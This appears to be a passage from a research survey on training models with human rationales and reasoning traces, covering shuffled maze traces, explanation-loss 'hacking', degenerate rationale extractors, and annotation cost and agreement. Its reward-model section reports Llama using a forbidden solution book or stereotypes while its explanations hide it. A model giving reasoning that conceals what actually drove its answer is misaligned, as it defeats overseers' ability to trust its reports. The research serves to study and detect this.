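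Accuracy on familiar questions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The three right-reason tests correlated at 0.33, 0.02 and 0.16, and adding them to accuracy on familiar questions did not improve the prediction. Adding the model's average confidence raised the correlation to 0.91, although this did not hold for LXMERT.

One reason may be that models can do well on these tests without learning what is relevant. Hiding random regions during training, which requires no annotations, raised accuracy from 48.8% to 73.6% when the model saw only the important regions. Training with the annotated regions raised it only slightly more, to 76.9%. A model trained on incomplete images handles them better, whichever parts are missing. Testing a model on new data is therefore a better way to find out how it will perform there.

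### Reasoning traces from the wrong problem

Researchers have applied the same control to models that write out their reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained a language model with 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the model wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always expands the one with the lowest value of

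$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the number remaining. The trace records every cell that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes with, so a program can replay a model's trace and check each step.

The researchers then shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but the reasoning before it came from another maze with different walls, start and goal. They trained some models on mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm, and others on grids of randomly placed walls, which they call Searchformer-style. They tested the models on five types of maze. They later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about 20 times larger, in the same ways. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which the model found a valid path.

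| Model and training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on Wilson mazes: paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| … with correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| … with swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| From scratch on Searchformer mazes: correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
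| … with swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes: paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| … with correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| … with swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

For models trained from scratch, traces from the wrong maze were about as useful as correct ones, and much more useful on some mazes. The Searchformer experiment gave similar results when repeated with a different starting point for the model and a different shuffling of the traces. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given.

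Each swapped trace is a real A\* search for a different problem, in the right format, with adjacent cells and costs that add up. A model could learn from these traces how movement on a grid works, and writing them gives it many more steps of computation before it commits to a path. The control shows that the trace did not have to concern the problem at hand, but it doesn't separate these other possible benefits.

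Training on correct traces may also have hurt performance. Across the tests, 36% of the traces from the model trained on correct Wilson traces were malformed, compared with 10% from the model trained on swapped ones. For the Searchformer models, the rates were 31% and 4%. A correct trace is hard to write because one mistake invalidates what follows, and many responses reached the maximum length without producing a valid path. A swapped trace can be any typical search, and training gives the model no reason to use it when producing the path. This explanation is an inference, but it would account for the irregular results when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell when a small proportion were swapped and recovered only as the proportion approached 100%. A model trained on both kinds has no consistent basis for relying on its own trace.

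Reinforcement learning on correct answers did not make the traces more meaningful. Afterward, the model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of Wilson mazes, and the model trained on correct traces solved 89.6%. The Searchformer model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

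### From small mazes to large models

Training on swapped traces greatly improved Qwen3-8B, which had solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes beforehand. But training on paths alone also improved it greatly, and worked better than swapped traces on four of the five maze types. Correct traces worked better than swapped traces on all five. These results support a narrower claim than that of Valmeekam and colleagues, who describe them as largely consistent with the results for models trained from scratch.

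The depth-first maze column is the most informative because paths alone left room for improvement. Correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, while swapped traces lowered it slightly, so the traces seem to have helped the pretrained model through their content. Swapped traces no longer gave the generic benefit that took the small model from 10% to 83%, perhaps because pretraining had already provided whatever the small model got from irrelevant traces. On the cave-like mazes made by a drunkard's walk, both kinds of trace did worse than none.

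The two experiments differ in more than pretraining. The larger model was trained on 50,000 mazes instead of 500,000, with traces written as English sentences, and training updated only a small set of added parameters. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that it may have seen maze problems before. They report similar findings from related work on question answering with pretrained models. Still, the results from models trained from scratch are weak evidence that large models can do without meaningful reasoning, because the one direct test of a larger model suggests the opposite. They better support the narrower conclusion that improved accuracy after training on reasoning doesn't by itself show that the model uses the reasoning as written.

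In LLaMA-2-7B, another pretrained model, the meaningless sequences that Zhu and colleagues tested likewise brought no benefit over training on answers alone.

### Scrambled explanations

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Larger language models and another model of the same size supplied the training scores and explanations. Adding the explanations lowered rating error in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality.

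The advantage usually carried over to new data. For example, a model trained to rate the naturalness of film dialogue had a mean squared error of 0.0385 on Amazon questions and answers without explanations and 0.0162 with them. On film dialogue, the error fell only from 0.0182 to 0.0129. Explanations slightly increased the error in a few pairings of training and test data.

To find out why explanations helped, Shah and colleagues replaced them with several kinds of random text while keeping the correct scores. Random words from a dictionary helped little, and on three of the datasets they did about as well as training on scores alone or slightly worse. Random words from the explanations consistently beat scores alone. Random words from explanations of conversations with the same score did better still, and the original explanations did best.

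The ranking of the results suggests that much of the benefit from scrambled text came from its vocabulary, although the study's summary presents it as evidence that structured noise can act as regularization. Even in the wrong order, words such as "repetitive" or "robotic" indicate what the rating is about, and when they come from explanations with the same score, they also indicate the score. Scrambled text therefore still contains information, just as a list of sentiment words is not a random highlight. The dictionary words are the cleaner control, and they account for little of the gain.

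Shah and colleagues also found that the first 25 to 50 words of an explanation were nearly as useful as the whole. The explanations tended to open with an overall verdict, so the model was partly learning to restate the score in words. Repeating the teachers' judgment in more detail may have made it easier to learn. We can't tell from this experiment whether the reasoning behind the judgment added anything, because no condition paired the same verdict and vocabulary with a bad argument.

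### Prediction: some of the gain will survive meaningless reasoning

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from their experiments that meaningful traces are unnecessary for good performance. The prediction here is weaker and is inferred from all the controls together. Supervising a chain of thought should help more on unfamiliar kinds of problems than on familiar ones. Part of the gain should remain when the reasoning, or the scores for its steps, no longer match the problem. That part should be largest for models that do badly without the supervision and shrink as the underlying model improves. The rest should depend on the content and appear mainly where the model uses the written steps to reach its answer.

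A test would compare three models: one trained on genuine step scores, one trained on the same scores shuffled among the steps of different solutions, and one trained on outcomes alone. The third is needed because misleading scores can harm a model, which would make genuine scores look better than they are. The test should include both familiar and unfamiliar problems. If shuffled scores never beat outcomes alone, even for weak models, the prediction of a generic benefit would be wrong. The prediction that content matters would be wrong if shuffled scores matched genuine ones for strong models on problems that require written steps.

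## Explanations that improve while the decision does not

Joshi and colleagues suspected that explanation regularization did harm where it acted on an unfaithful estimate of what the model used. The same weakness affects most training on explanations, which minimizes a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the model's explanation differs from a person's. Neither term measures whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. A model can therefore do well on both by giving a humanlike explanation for an answer it reached some other way.

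### Two low losses and a hidden shortcut

A two-feature model is enough to show this. For each film review, $x_1$ is +1 if the review contains "superb" and −1 if it contains "dreadful", while $x_2$ is +1 if it contains "movie" and −1 if it contains "film". Each review is labeled +1 or −1, and in the training reviews both features always match the label. Annotators highlighted only the words that determine $x_1$.

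The model's lower layer computes two values, one for each word:

$$h_1 = b\,x_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_2$$

The upper layer uses attention weights $\hat{a}_1$ and $\hat{a}_2$ to combine $h_1$ and $h_2$ into a score, $s = 5(\hat{a}_1 h_1 + \hat{a}_2 h_2)$, and gives "positive" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The explanation loss is the average difference between the attention weights and the highlight, which is 1 for the first word and 0 for the second. The last column of the table shows the output of three versions of the model for a new review that contains "superb" and "film".

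| Basis of the answer | $b, c$ | $\hat{a}_1, \hat{a}_2$ | Task loss | Explanation loss | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb" or "dreadful" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 99.3% |
| "Movie" or "film", visibly | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.7% |
| "Movie" or "film", hidden | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.7% |

In the hidden version, the lower layer copies the choice between "movie" and "film" into the value for the highlighted word. All the attention then falls on the right word, although the word itself has no effect. Raising $\lambda$ cannot help because the explanation loss is already zero. If "superb" occasionally appeared in negative training reviews, the hidden shortcut would have the lower total loss.

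This is even easier with a free-text explanation. If separate parameters produce the explanation, training can adjust them to output "the reviewer calls it superb" without changing $b$, $c$ or the attention weights.

A measure that covers the whole computation would reveal the shortcut. The score changes by $5\hat{a}_1 b$ per unit of $x_1$ and by $5(\hat{a}_1 c + \hat{a}_2)$ per unit of $x_2$. These changes are 5 and 0 for the first version and 0 and 5 for the hidden one.

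### Attention that matches the highlights

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for this failure in real classifiers. They trained BigBird on short film reviews with a penalty on its top-layer attention, then estimated each word's influence in the same models using methods the penalty did not target. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and ALTI and DecompX also trace influence through the whole network. The table gives the percentage chance that each method ranks a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one, where random guessing would score 50. The last column is macro F1 on familiar reviews.

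| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Strict limit on attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |

The penalty improved the measure it targeted by 43 points and barely changed the others. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss, and suggest that the model keeps its implausible computations in lower layers, where the penalty doesn't apply. Performance on the long film reviews still rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mostly because fewer training runs went badly. There was little sign that the models relied more on the highlighted words, so this gain looks more like regularization than learning from reasons.

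To change what the model relied on, the researchers also had to apply the penalty to an estimate that covers all layers and require a low explanation loss, instead of letting training trade it against accuracy. Every estimate then moved towards the highlights, but macro F1 fell on all the datasets, both familiar and unfamiliar. The training highlights came from a heuristic, so more complete ones might have reduced accuracy less.

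### When the choice of words gives away the answer

Extract-then-predict models seem to avoid the problem because the predictor receives only the extracted words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed such a model in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* and trained it, without human highlights, to favor correct answers from short, connected extracts.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure called degeneration, in which a model meets these requirements with a meaningless extract. For example, the extractor could pass on the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, and the predictor could then answer perfectly from the word's position alone. The extractor could also pass on a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. In both cases, the extractor has already classified the review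 from the full text, and the extract only transmits the result.

A model can come to rely on meaningless text by accident. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a beer review with a negative label for aroma. The review contains the phrase "stale cereal grains dominate", but the model extracted only a hyphen and still answered correctly. Early in training, the extractor chooses text almost at random and may happen to pick hyphens more often in negative reviews. The predictor learns this coincidence, and training then rewards the extractor for picking more hyphens.

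Predictors easily learn such coincidences. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trained one on a random 10% of the words in each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor did not do well on new reviews, but an extractor learns from the predictor's performance in training, where the coincidences appear to help prediction.

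*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* reports this failure in most training runs with one network, which eventually extracted the first sentence for one class and a later sentence for the other. The researchers had to discard versions of the model whose extracts came from clearly different positions in the two classes.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tested for such signals by training a classifier on only the positions of the extracted words. For the 2016 design, the classifier predicted the model's answer 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 41% of the time on news stories with four possible topics, where chance was 25%. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, since positive and negative reviews might tend to put their verdicts in different places, but nothing in the training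 prevented it from using them.

### Extractors that decide first

Training an extractor on human highlights would discourage it from choosing hyphens, but wouldn't stop it from deciding the answer itself. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film an interesting history of Iran and adds that the reviewer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The extractor has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has learned from human highlights that people don't give the name of a country as a reason. It therefore classifies the review by "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", from which the predictor answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer, but a reader of the highlight would think the model had simply misread "disappointed".

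The example is hypothetical, but *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a model is easy to construct. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive or negative. The extractor then selects the three most positive or most negative words to match that decision. The extract looks sensible and is all the predictor sees, but the classifier's decision is as opaque as before.

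They also replaced single words with close synonyms in the inputs to two trained models. When the answer stayed the same, the extract still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other. This instability makes the extractors' choices hard to interpret, though it doesn't show that they decided first. Graduate students who tried to match extracts to the original and altered sentences got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give.

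### Repairs and their results

Yu and colleagues added a second predictor that sees only the words the extractor left out. If the extract is a comma, the leftover text still contains all the evidence, and the second predictor does well. The extractor therefore pays a penalty of

$$\max(\mathcal{L}_p - \mathcal{L}_c + h,\ 0)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the error of the main predictor, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the error of the second one, and $h$ is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the leftovers are worse evidence than the extract by at least $h$.

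They tested this on beer reviews, extracting about 10% of the words, with both the 2016 design and a version whose extractor first predicts the label and then uses that prediction to choose words. Precision is the percentage of extracted words that humans had also highlighted.

| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| … with second predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Extractor predicts the label first | 87.1 | 68.4 |
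| … with second predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Letting the extractor predict the label raised accuracy almost to the 87.6% of a model that read the full text, but the extracts became much worse. The second predictor restored their quality but lowered accuracy by about one point. People who saw only the leftover text also judged it insufficient to determine the sentiment more often, in 54.0% of cases compared with 43.5% for the 2016 design.

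Zheng and colleagues point out a loophole in this repair. The extractor can select all the real evidence and add the first word or two as a code. The second predictor then has no evidence to use, but the main predictor can still answer from the code.

Other repairs change what the predictor learns. In 2022, Liu and colleagues noticed that predictors learned faster than extractors and so adapted to bad extracts. Slowing the predictor to about a fifth of the extractor's learning rate gave the best extracts. They then had the two parts share the network that reads the text, so that both learned at the same pace. Sharing the network improved the match with human highlights, measured by F1, by up to 10.3% over earlier methods. F1 combines precision with the share of highlighted words that the extractor found.

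Liu and colleagues (2025) train an attacker to find words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. They then train the predictor to give even odds on whatever the attacker picks. F1 improved over the 2016 design in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. On hotel reviews about service, the 2016 design was 97.5% accurate but had an F1 of only 33.5. With the new training, F1 rose to 47.1 and accuracy was 97.0%, so accuracy gave almost no indication of the quality of the extracts.

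These scores measure plausibility, so they cannot rule out an extractor that decides the label from "Iran" and then selects "disappointed". *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) checks extracts without human highlights by training a separate evaluator on random subsets of the input. Random selection carries no information about the label, so the evaluator cannot learn to read the label from the extractor's choices and has to judge the selected content. This check detects a meaningless extract, but it would still accept "disappointed" as evidence for a negative review.

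Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor answers from the full text before a selector picks supporting words. A final step verifies that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selector therefore cannot influence the answer, and accuracy doesn't suffer. However, the selected words are only evidence for the answer and may not include everything the predictor used.

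None of these repairs has solved the problem. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still lists both extractors that dominate the decision and predictors that adapt to bad extracts as problems a new method has to address.

### What a preference test can measure

Readers prefer explanations from models trained on human highlights. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two versions of Zhang and colleagues' network for classifying film reviews, with sentence weights learned either from human highlights or from the labels alone. Crowd workers saw the three sentences each version weighted most heavily and chose the set that better supported the classification. They preferred the version trained on highlights for 43% of the reviews and the other version for 20%, and judged the two equal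 for 36%.

The examples make the preference easy to understand. For one positive review, the version trained on highlights selected a sentence that called the performances "absolutely breathtaking", while the other version ranked first a sentence about the limits of New York society.

But the workers judged how well the sentences supported a label, which they could do without knowing anything about the model. A program with no connection to the classifier could have won the same test by finding persuasive sentences. The sentence weights did enter the network's calculation, so these explanations had some connection to the decision, but the preference test doesn't measure how strong it was.

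The workers also saw only the 166 of 200 reviews that both versions had classified correctly. When both were wrong, the version trained on highlights tended to choose sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other chose more sentences that supported the right one. Judging from the published accuracies, both were wrong on only about nine reviews, and Strout and colleagues call the analysis too small to be conclusive. If the pattern holds, the explanations workers preferred would make mistakes harder to notice. The VisFIS experiments showed that a plausible explanation is evidence of a correct answer only when it is also faithful.

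### Testing whether labels and explanations go together

Labels and explanations can stay connected when a model is trained on both. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a pretrained language model, to write a label followed by an explanation. They note that a large model could learn to do both well without using shared information, and they devised two tests for a connection. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with written explanations.

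The first test adds random noise to the model's input and checks whether labels and explanations fail at the same noise level. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. With moderate noise, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. With more noise, both turned into gibberish. To measure explanation quality across a dataset, the researchers recorded how much the explanations helped another model find the right answer. Labels and explanations deteriorated at similar noise levels on all three datasets.

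The second test hides the input words that most affect the label, retrains the model and checks whether the explanations get worse. It then does the reverse, hiding the words that most affect the explanation and checking whether the label predictions get worse. In both cases, hiding these words did more harm than hiding random ones.

Wiegreffe and colleagues present these results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is weaker because enough noise would stop any model from processing the question, so its labels and explanations would fail together even if unrelated processes produced them. The second test could detect a model that labels reviews by the word "film" and explains the labels by the word "superb", because hiding "film" would leave the explanations intact. It could not show that the model used the words shared by the label and the explanation in the way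 the explanation describes.

The researchers also tried explain-and-predict pipelines, whose answers depend on the explanation by design, but these produced worse explanations. On the first version of CoS-E, a model that read only the explanation found the right answer 53% of the time with the pipelines' explanations, 62% with explanations written alongside a label, and 85% with human explanations.

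### Reward models that see only the text

The same gap appears when a reward model judges a chain of thought. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which it was instructed not to use. Having a reward model choose one of 16 responses to each problem raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model scores correct answers higher and admissions of breaking the rule lower, but it cannot detect whether a response relied on the book.

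Part of the improvement was legitimate, because choosing among 16 responses also helped when the book did not contain the solution. The advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Clearer evidence of harm comes from a second task, in which the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions. Selecting responses with the reward model raised the rate of stereotypical choices from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the increase caused by naming a profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

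The researchers then removed the solution or the profession from the prompt and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, they added a note to the original response that the model had used the forbidden information, so that the reward model could penalize it. Without these notes, training Llama on the larger reward model's preferences raised the share of unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task from 14% to 25%. With them, the share fell to 8% or 12%, depending on the rule for adding a note. On the algebra problems, the notes made little difference. The method also requires developers to know in advance which information the model should not use.

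### Prediction: pressure on a report improves the report first

The results for reward models concern chains of thought directly, but the general prediction is inferred from all this work. When training scores what a chain of thought says, the text should improve sooner, and by more, than the process that produces the answer. A model can change its wording to raise the score without losing accuracy, but if it stops using an effective shortcut, it may lose accuracy until it learns a better method. The gap should be widest when the model can answer without the text and the score depends on the text alone. It should narrow when the answer depends on the written steps, or when the score includes a test of what influenced the answer.

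These studies compare finished models, so they don't show the order of events during training. To find out, researchers could save a model at regular intervals and measure both how its reasoning scores and how much its answers change when they remove a forbidden cue. The prediction would be wrong if reliance on the cue fell as early and as far as mentions of it, even on problems that the model can solve without writing anything.

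## What annotation costs and how far annotators agree

Most experiments so far compared models trained on the same examples with and without rationales. This comparison overstates the benefit of rationales, because an annotator could have spent the time explaining one label on labelling more examples. It also doesn't show whose reasons the model learns, since people who agree on a label often justify it differently.

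### How long it takes to give a reason

Zaidan and colleagues timed two of the researchers and two paid students on 150 film reviews. Each person labelled 50 reviews, highlighted evidence in another 50 whose labels they already knew, and did both for the remaining 50. Doing both took the students 1.6 and 4.5 times as long as labelling alone, and the researchers 1.9 and 2.4 times as long.

The second student's ratio is high partly because that student labelled quickly, at about 28 seconds a review, and marked ten phrases in each. All four people averaged between 5 and 13 extra seconds per highlight.

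Labelling a review already involves reading it and noticing some evidence, so marking that evidence at the same time repeats little of the work. All four people were 4% to 38% faster when they labelled and highlighted together than when they did the two jobs separately. Knowing the label in advance saved the students almost no time, so adding highlights to a collection that people have already labelled is wasteful. Zaidan and colleagues thought film reviews were close to the worst case, because the annotator marks several phrases for a single yes-or-no judgment.

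Later measurements fall in the same range. Joshi and colleagues paid 178 crowd workers to annotate short film reviews. A label took 141 seconds on average, and a label with highlights took 263 seconds, or 1.9 times as long. The 2007 students needed between 28 and 62 seconds to label a much longer review, so the crowd workers' times probably include pauses or time spent reading the instructions, which would make the ratio too low. In *Explaining Why* (2022), Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues had 332 people judge the same ten film reviews under different conditions. Highlighting took about 2.5 times as long as labels alone, and 3.8 times as long when people also had to mark evidence for the opposite verdict.

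*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) found that asking for rationales added almost no time. Crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and some also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. Workers who had completed at least 20 of these tasks took 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it.

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, suggest several reasons for the difference from 2007, including that pasting one excerpt is less work than marking many phrases and that the earlier annotators may have been more thoughtful. The 29-second figure applies only to experienced workers, who made up 8% of the workforce and supplied about half the judgments. Newcomers were slower, and task times fell more gradually with practice when workers had to supply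 an excerpt.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a plain label takes one unit of time and a label with a rationale takes $k$ units. An annotator who labels $N$ examples and explains a share $h$ of them spends

$$N\,\big(1 + h(k-1)\big)$$

units of time. The rationales are worth collecting only if the resulting model beats one trained on that many plain labels. If a rationale doubles the time and every example has one, the model must beat twice as many plain labels.

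The 2007 results allow this comparison because training on 800 reviews with highlights gave slightly higher accuracy than training on 1,600 with labels alone, even when only half of the 800 had highlights. The table uses each measured ratio to show how many plain labels would take the same effort as annotating those 800 reviews. A figure below 1,600 means that annotating them took less effort than labeling 1,600 reviews.

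| Source of the ratio | $k$ | 800 reviews, all highlighted | 800 reviews, half highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell and colleagues, experienced workers | 1.1 | 860 | 830 |
| Zaidan and colleagues, student 1 | 1.6 | 1,270 | 1,030 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 1.9 | 1,500 | 1,150 |
| Zaidan and colleagues, researcher 1 | 1.9 | 1,540 | 1,170 |
| Zaidan and colleagues, researcher 2 | 2.4 | 1,910 | 1,360 |
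| Sullivan and colleagues | 2.5 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Zaidan and colleagues, student 2 | 4.5 | 3,610 | 2,200 |

The benefit of highlighting every review is roughly equal to the added effort, while highlighting half of them is worth the effort for everyone except the second student. The first row overstates the benefit, since a model probably learns less from one pasted excerpt than from eight highlighted phrases.

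Highlights' advantage was also small, at most 0.8 points, or fewer than two of the 200 test reviews. Plain labels were easier to beat by then, because doubling them from 800 to 1,600 had raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. For a pretrained model, the same calculation would usually go against highlights, because they often add nothing to its accuracy on familiar data.

Joshi and colleagues compared highlighting with labelling for equal annotation time, testing on unfamiliar data, where highlights are most likely to help. They started with 1,000 labelled reviews and simulated up to 48 more hours of annotation, spent on labelling new reviews, highlighting the existing ones, or doing both for new reviews. They report that 30 minutes of highlighting helped about as much on unfamiliar reviews as 24 hours of labelling. By their time estimates, 16 highlighted reviews would therefore help about as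 much as 615 labelled ones.

Their results on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict make this hard to believe. The starting model handled 71.8% of these reviews consistently. Adding highlights to five reviews raised the figure to 73.8%, and adding four plain labels lowered it to 68.2%. Four labels among a thousand should hardly matter, so most of the difference is probably variation between the three training runs in each condition. The results after 48 hours are steadier. The model reached 77.1% with 1,229 new labels and 78.7% with 657 new reviews that had both labels and highlights, which is again close to break-even.

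### When giving a reason improves the label

Labels on the web pages were better when workers also gave a rationale, whereas the break-even calculation assumes they are equally good either way. A single worker's judgment matched the expert's 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. Agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. McDonnell and colleagues obtained these gains without using the excerpts. They suggest that having to justify an answer makes workers think harder, and that inventing a plausible excerpt for a random answer is as much work as doing the task honestly.

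In a third version of the task, a reviewer saw the first worker's judgment and excerpt, and either confirmed or changed the judgment. Reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong judgments and made none of the right ones wrong. Together, one worker and one reviewer were right 85% of the time, while a majority vote of five workers without excerpts was right 84% of the time. At the speed of experienced workers, the worker and reviewer need 55 seconds of labor in total, compared with 135 for the five workers.

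The two versions of the task may have attracted different workers. Both paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay could have affected the comparison. For example, careless workers might have avoided the version that asked for more work. Experience doesn't explain the gain, at least in the 43% of the data that wasn't later lost. Newcomers improved from 61.5% to 74.7%, and experienced workers from 63% to 78.5%.

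Giving reasons can make annotators' labels more accurate only on tasks where they often make mistakes. The 2007 annotators already labelled 92% to 97% of film reviews correctly, so they had little room to improve.

### People agree on the verdict and mark different words

In 2007, all four annotators gave the same label to 89% of the reviews, but their highlights matched much less often. The table shows the percentage of each annotator's highlights that overlapped with another annotator's by at least one word.

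| Highlights by | Average per review | Student 1 | Student 2 | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 5.0 | – | 69.6 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 91.4 |
| Student 2 | 10.1 | 42.3 | – | 50.2 | 67.8 | 80.9 |
| Researcher 1 | 6.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 | – | 79.9 | 90.9 |
| Researcher 2 | 11.4 | 39.7 | 56.2 | 49.3 | – | 75.5 |

The lowest and highest figures, 39.7% and 80.1%, come from the same two people. Student 1 marked five phrases per review and researcher 2 marked eleven, with about four in common. Those four were most of student 1's phrases but less than half of researcher 2's. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from differences in how thorough people were. At least three quarters of each person's highlights were also marked by somebody else.

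A few highlights did conflict. Researcher 2 mislabelled some positive reviews as negative, and supported this with parts of four phrases that researcher 1 had marked as praise. One compared the film *Beloved* to "an incredibly difficult chamber drama paired with a ghost story", where "difficult" could be a compliment or a criticism depending on the reader. Another conceded the film's "numerous flaws" but then said that it all comes together, so it contained evidence for both verdicts.

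The larger study by Sullivan and colleagues also found that people agreed more on labels than on reasons, with agreement close to 1 for labels and about 0.3 for highlighted words. Sullivan and colleagues also varied the instructions and the highlighting tool. Six sets of instructions, including those from 2007, made no significant difference to how much people marked. The tool mattered much more. The median participant marked 14.2% of the words when they could drag the mouse across a phrase, and 5.7% when they had to click each word.

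The tool also changed which words people marked. In a review containing the phrase "worst movie I have seen", all 18 people in each group marked "worst". Nine of those who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with three of those who had to click. In a second click group, whose instructions mentioned "words" instead of "words and phrases", only one person did. Agreement within that group was slightly higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.29 in the first click group.

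Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, designed their instructions around the same distinction. They expected "word" to produce single words and "part" to produce continuous phrases. A model trained to match highlights will learn whether annotators marked words or phrases, along with their reasons. If a tool makes highlighting tedious, annotators will leave more good evidence unmarked, and explanation regularization will train the model to ignore it.

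Annotations are more consistent when they are pooled from many people. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people marked each word and correlated these counts between groups with different instructions. The correlations were about 0.6 for groups of three people and above 0.9 for groups of 18. The annotations in a dataset with one to three annotators per example therefore depend partly on who happened to make them.

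### Whose reasons

Some of the variation follows social groups. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited Black, Latino and white annotators in two age bands and asked them to label and highlight examples from two sentiment datasets and one dataset of common-sense questions. Each example had six annotators, one from each group. All six chose the same label for 44% and 58% of the examples in the two sentiment datasets and for 32% of the common-sense questions.

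The researchers compared highlights only on examples that annotators had labeled the same way, so differences in labels could not explain differences in highlights. On the sentiment tasks, young Black annotators' highlights matched other people's least. White annotators' highlights were, on average, the most similar to everyone else's.

These are averages over dozens of people per group, so they can reveal systematic differences. But no two members of the same group annotated the same example, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is between groups and how much is between individuals. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the annotations, mostly because people described their ethnicity differently in the survey than on the recruitment site.

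Jakobsen and colleagues also estimated which words 16 language models relied on. On the sentiment tasks, these words generally matched older annotators' highlights better than younger ones'. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, compared with an average match score of only 0.29. Larger models classified more accurately, but in most comparisons they matched people's highlights less well. A model therefore doesn't need to match one group's highlights well to be accurate, and those highlights aren't a neutral standard for judging its reasons.

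### Telling mistakes from alternatives

Agreement can be low even when annotators are careful. If a review contains six equally good reasons for its verdict and two people each mark three at random, on average half of one person's highlights will match the other's. Jakobsen and colleagues give a real example. One question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is "bus depot". One person could mark "people standing" and another "a line outside", and both would be right.

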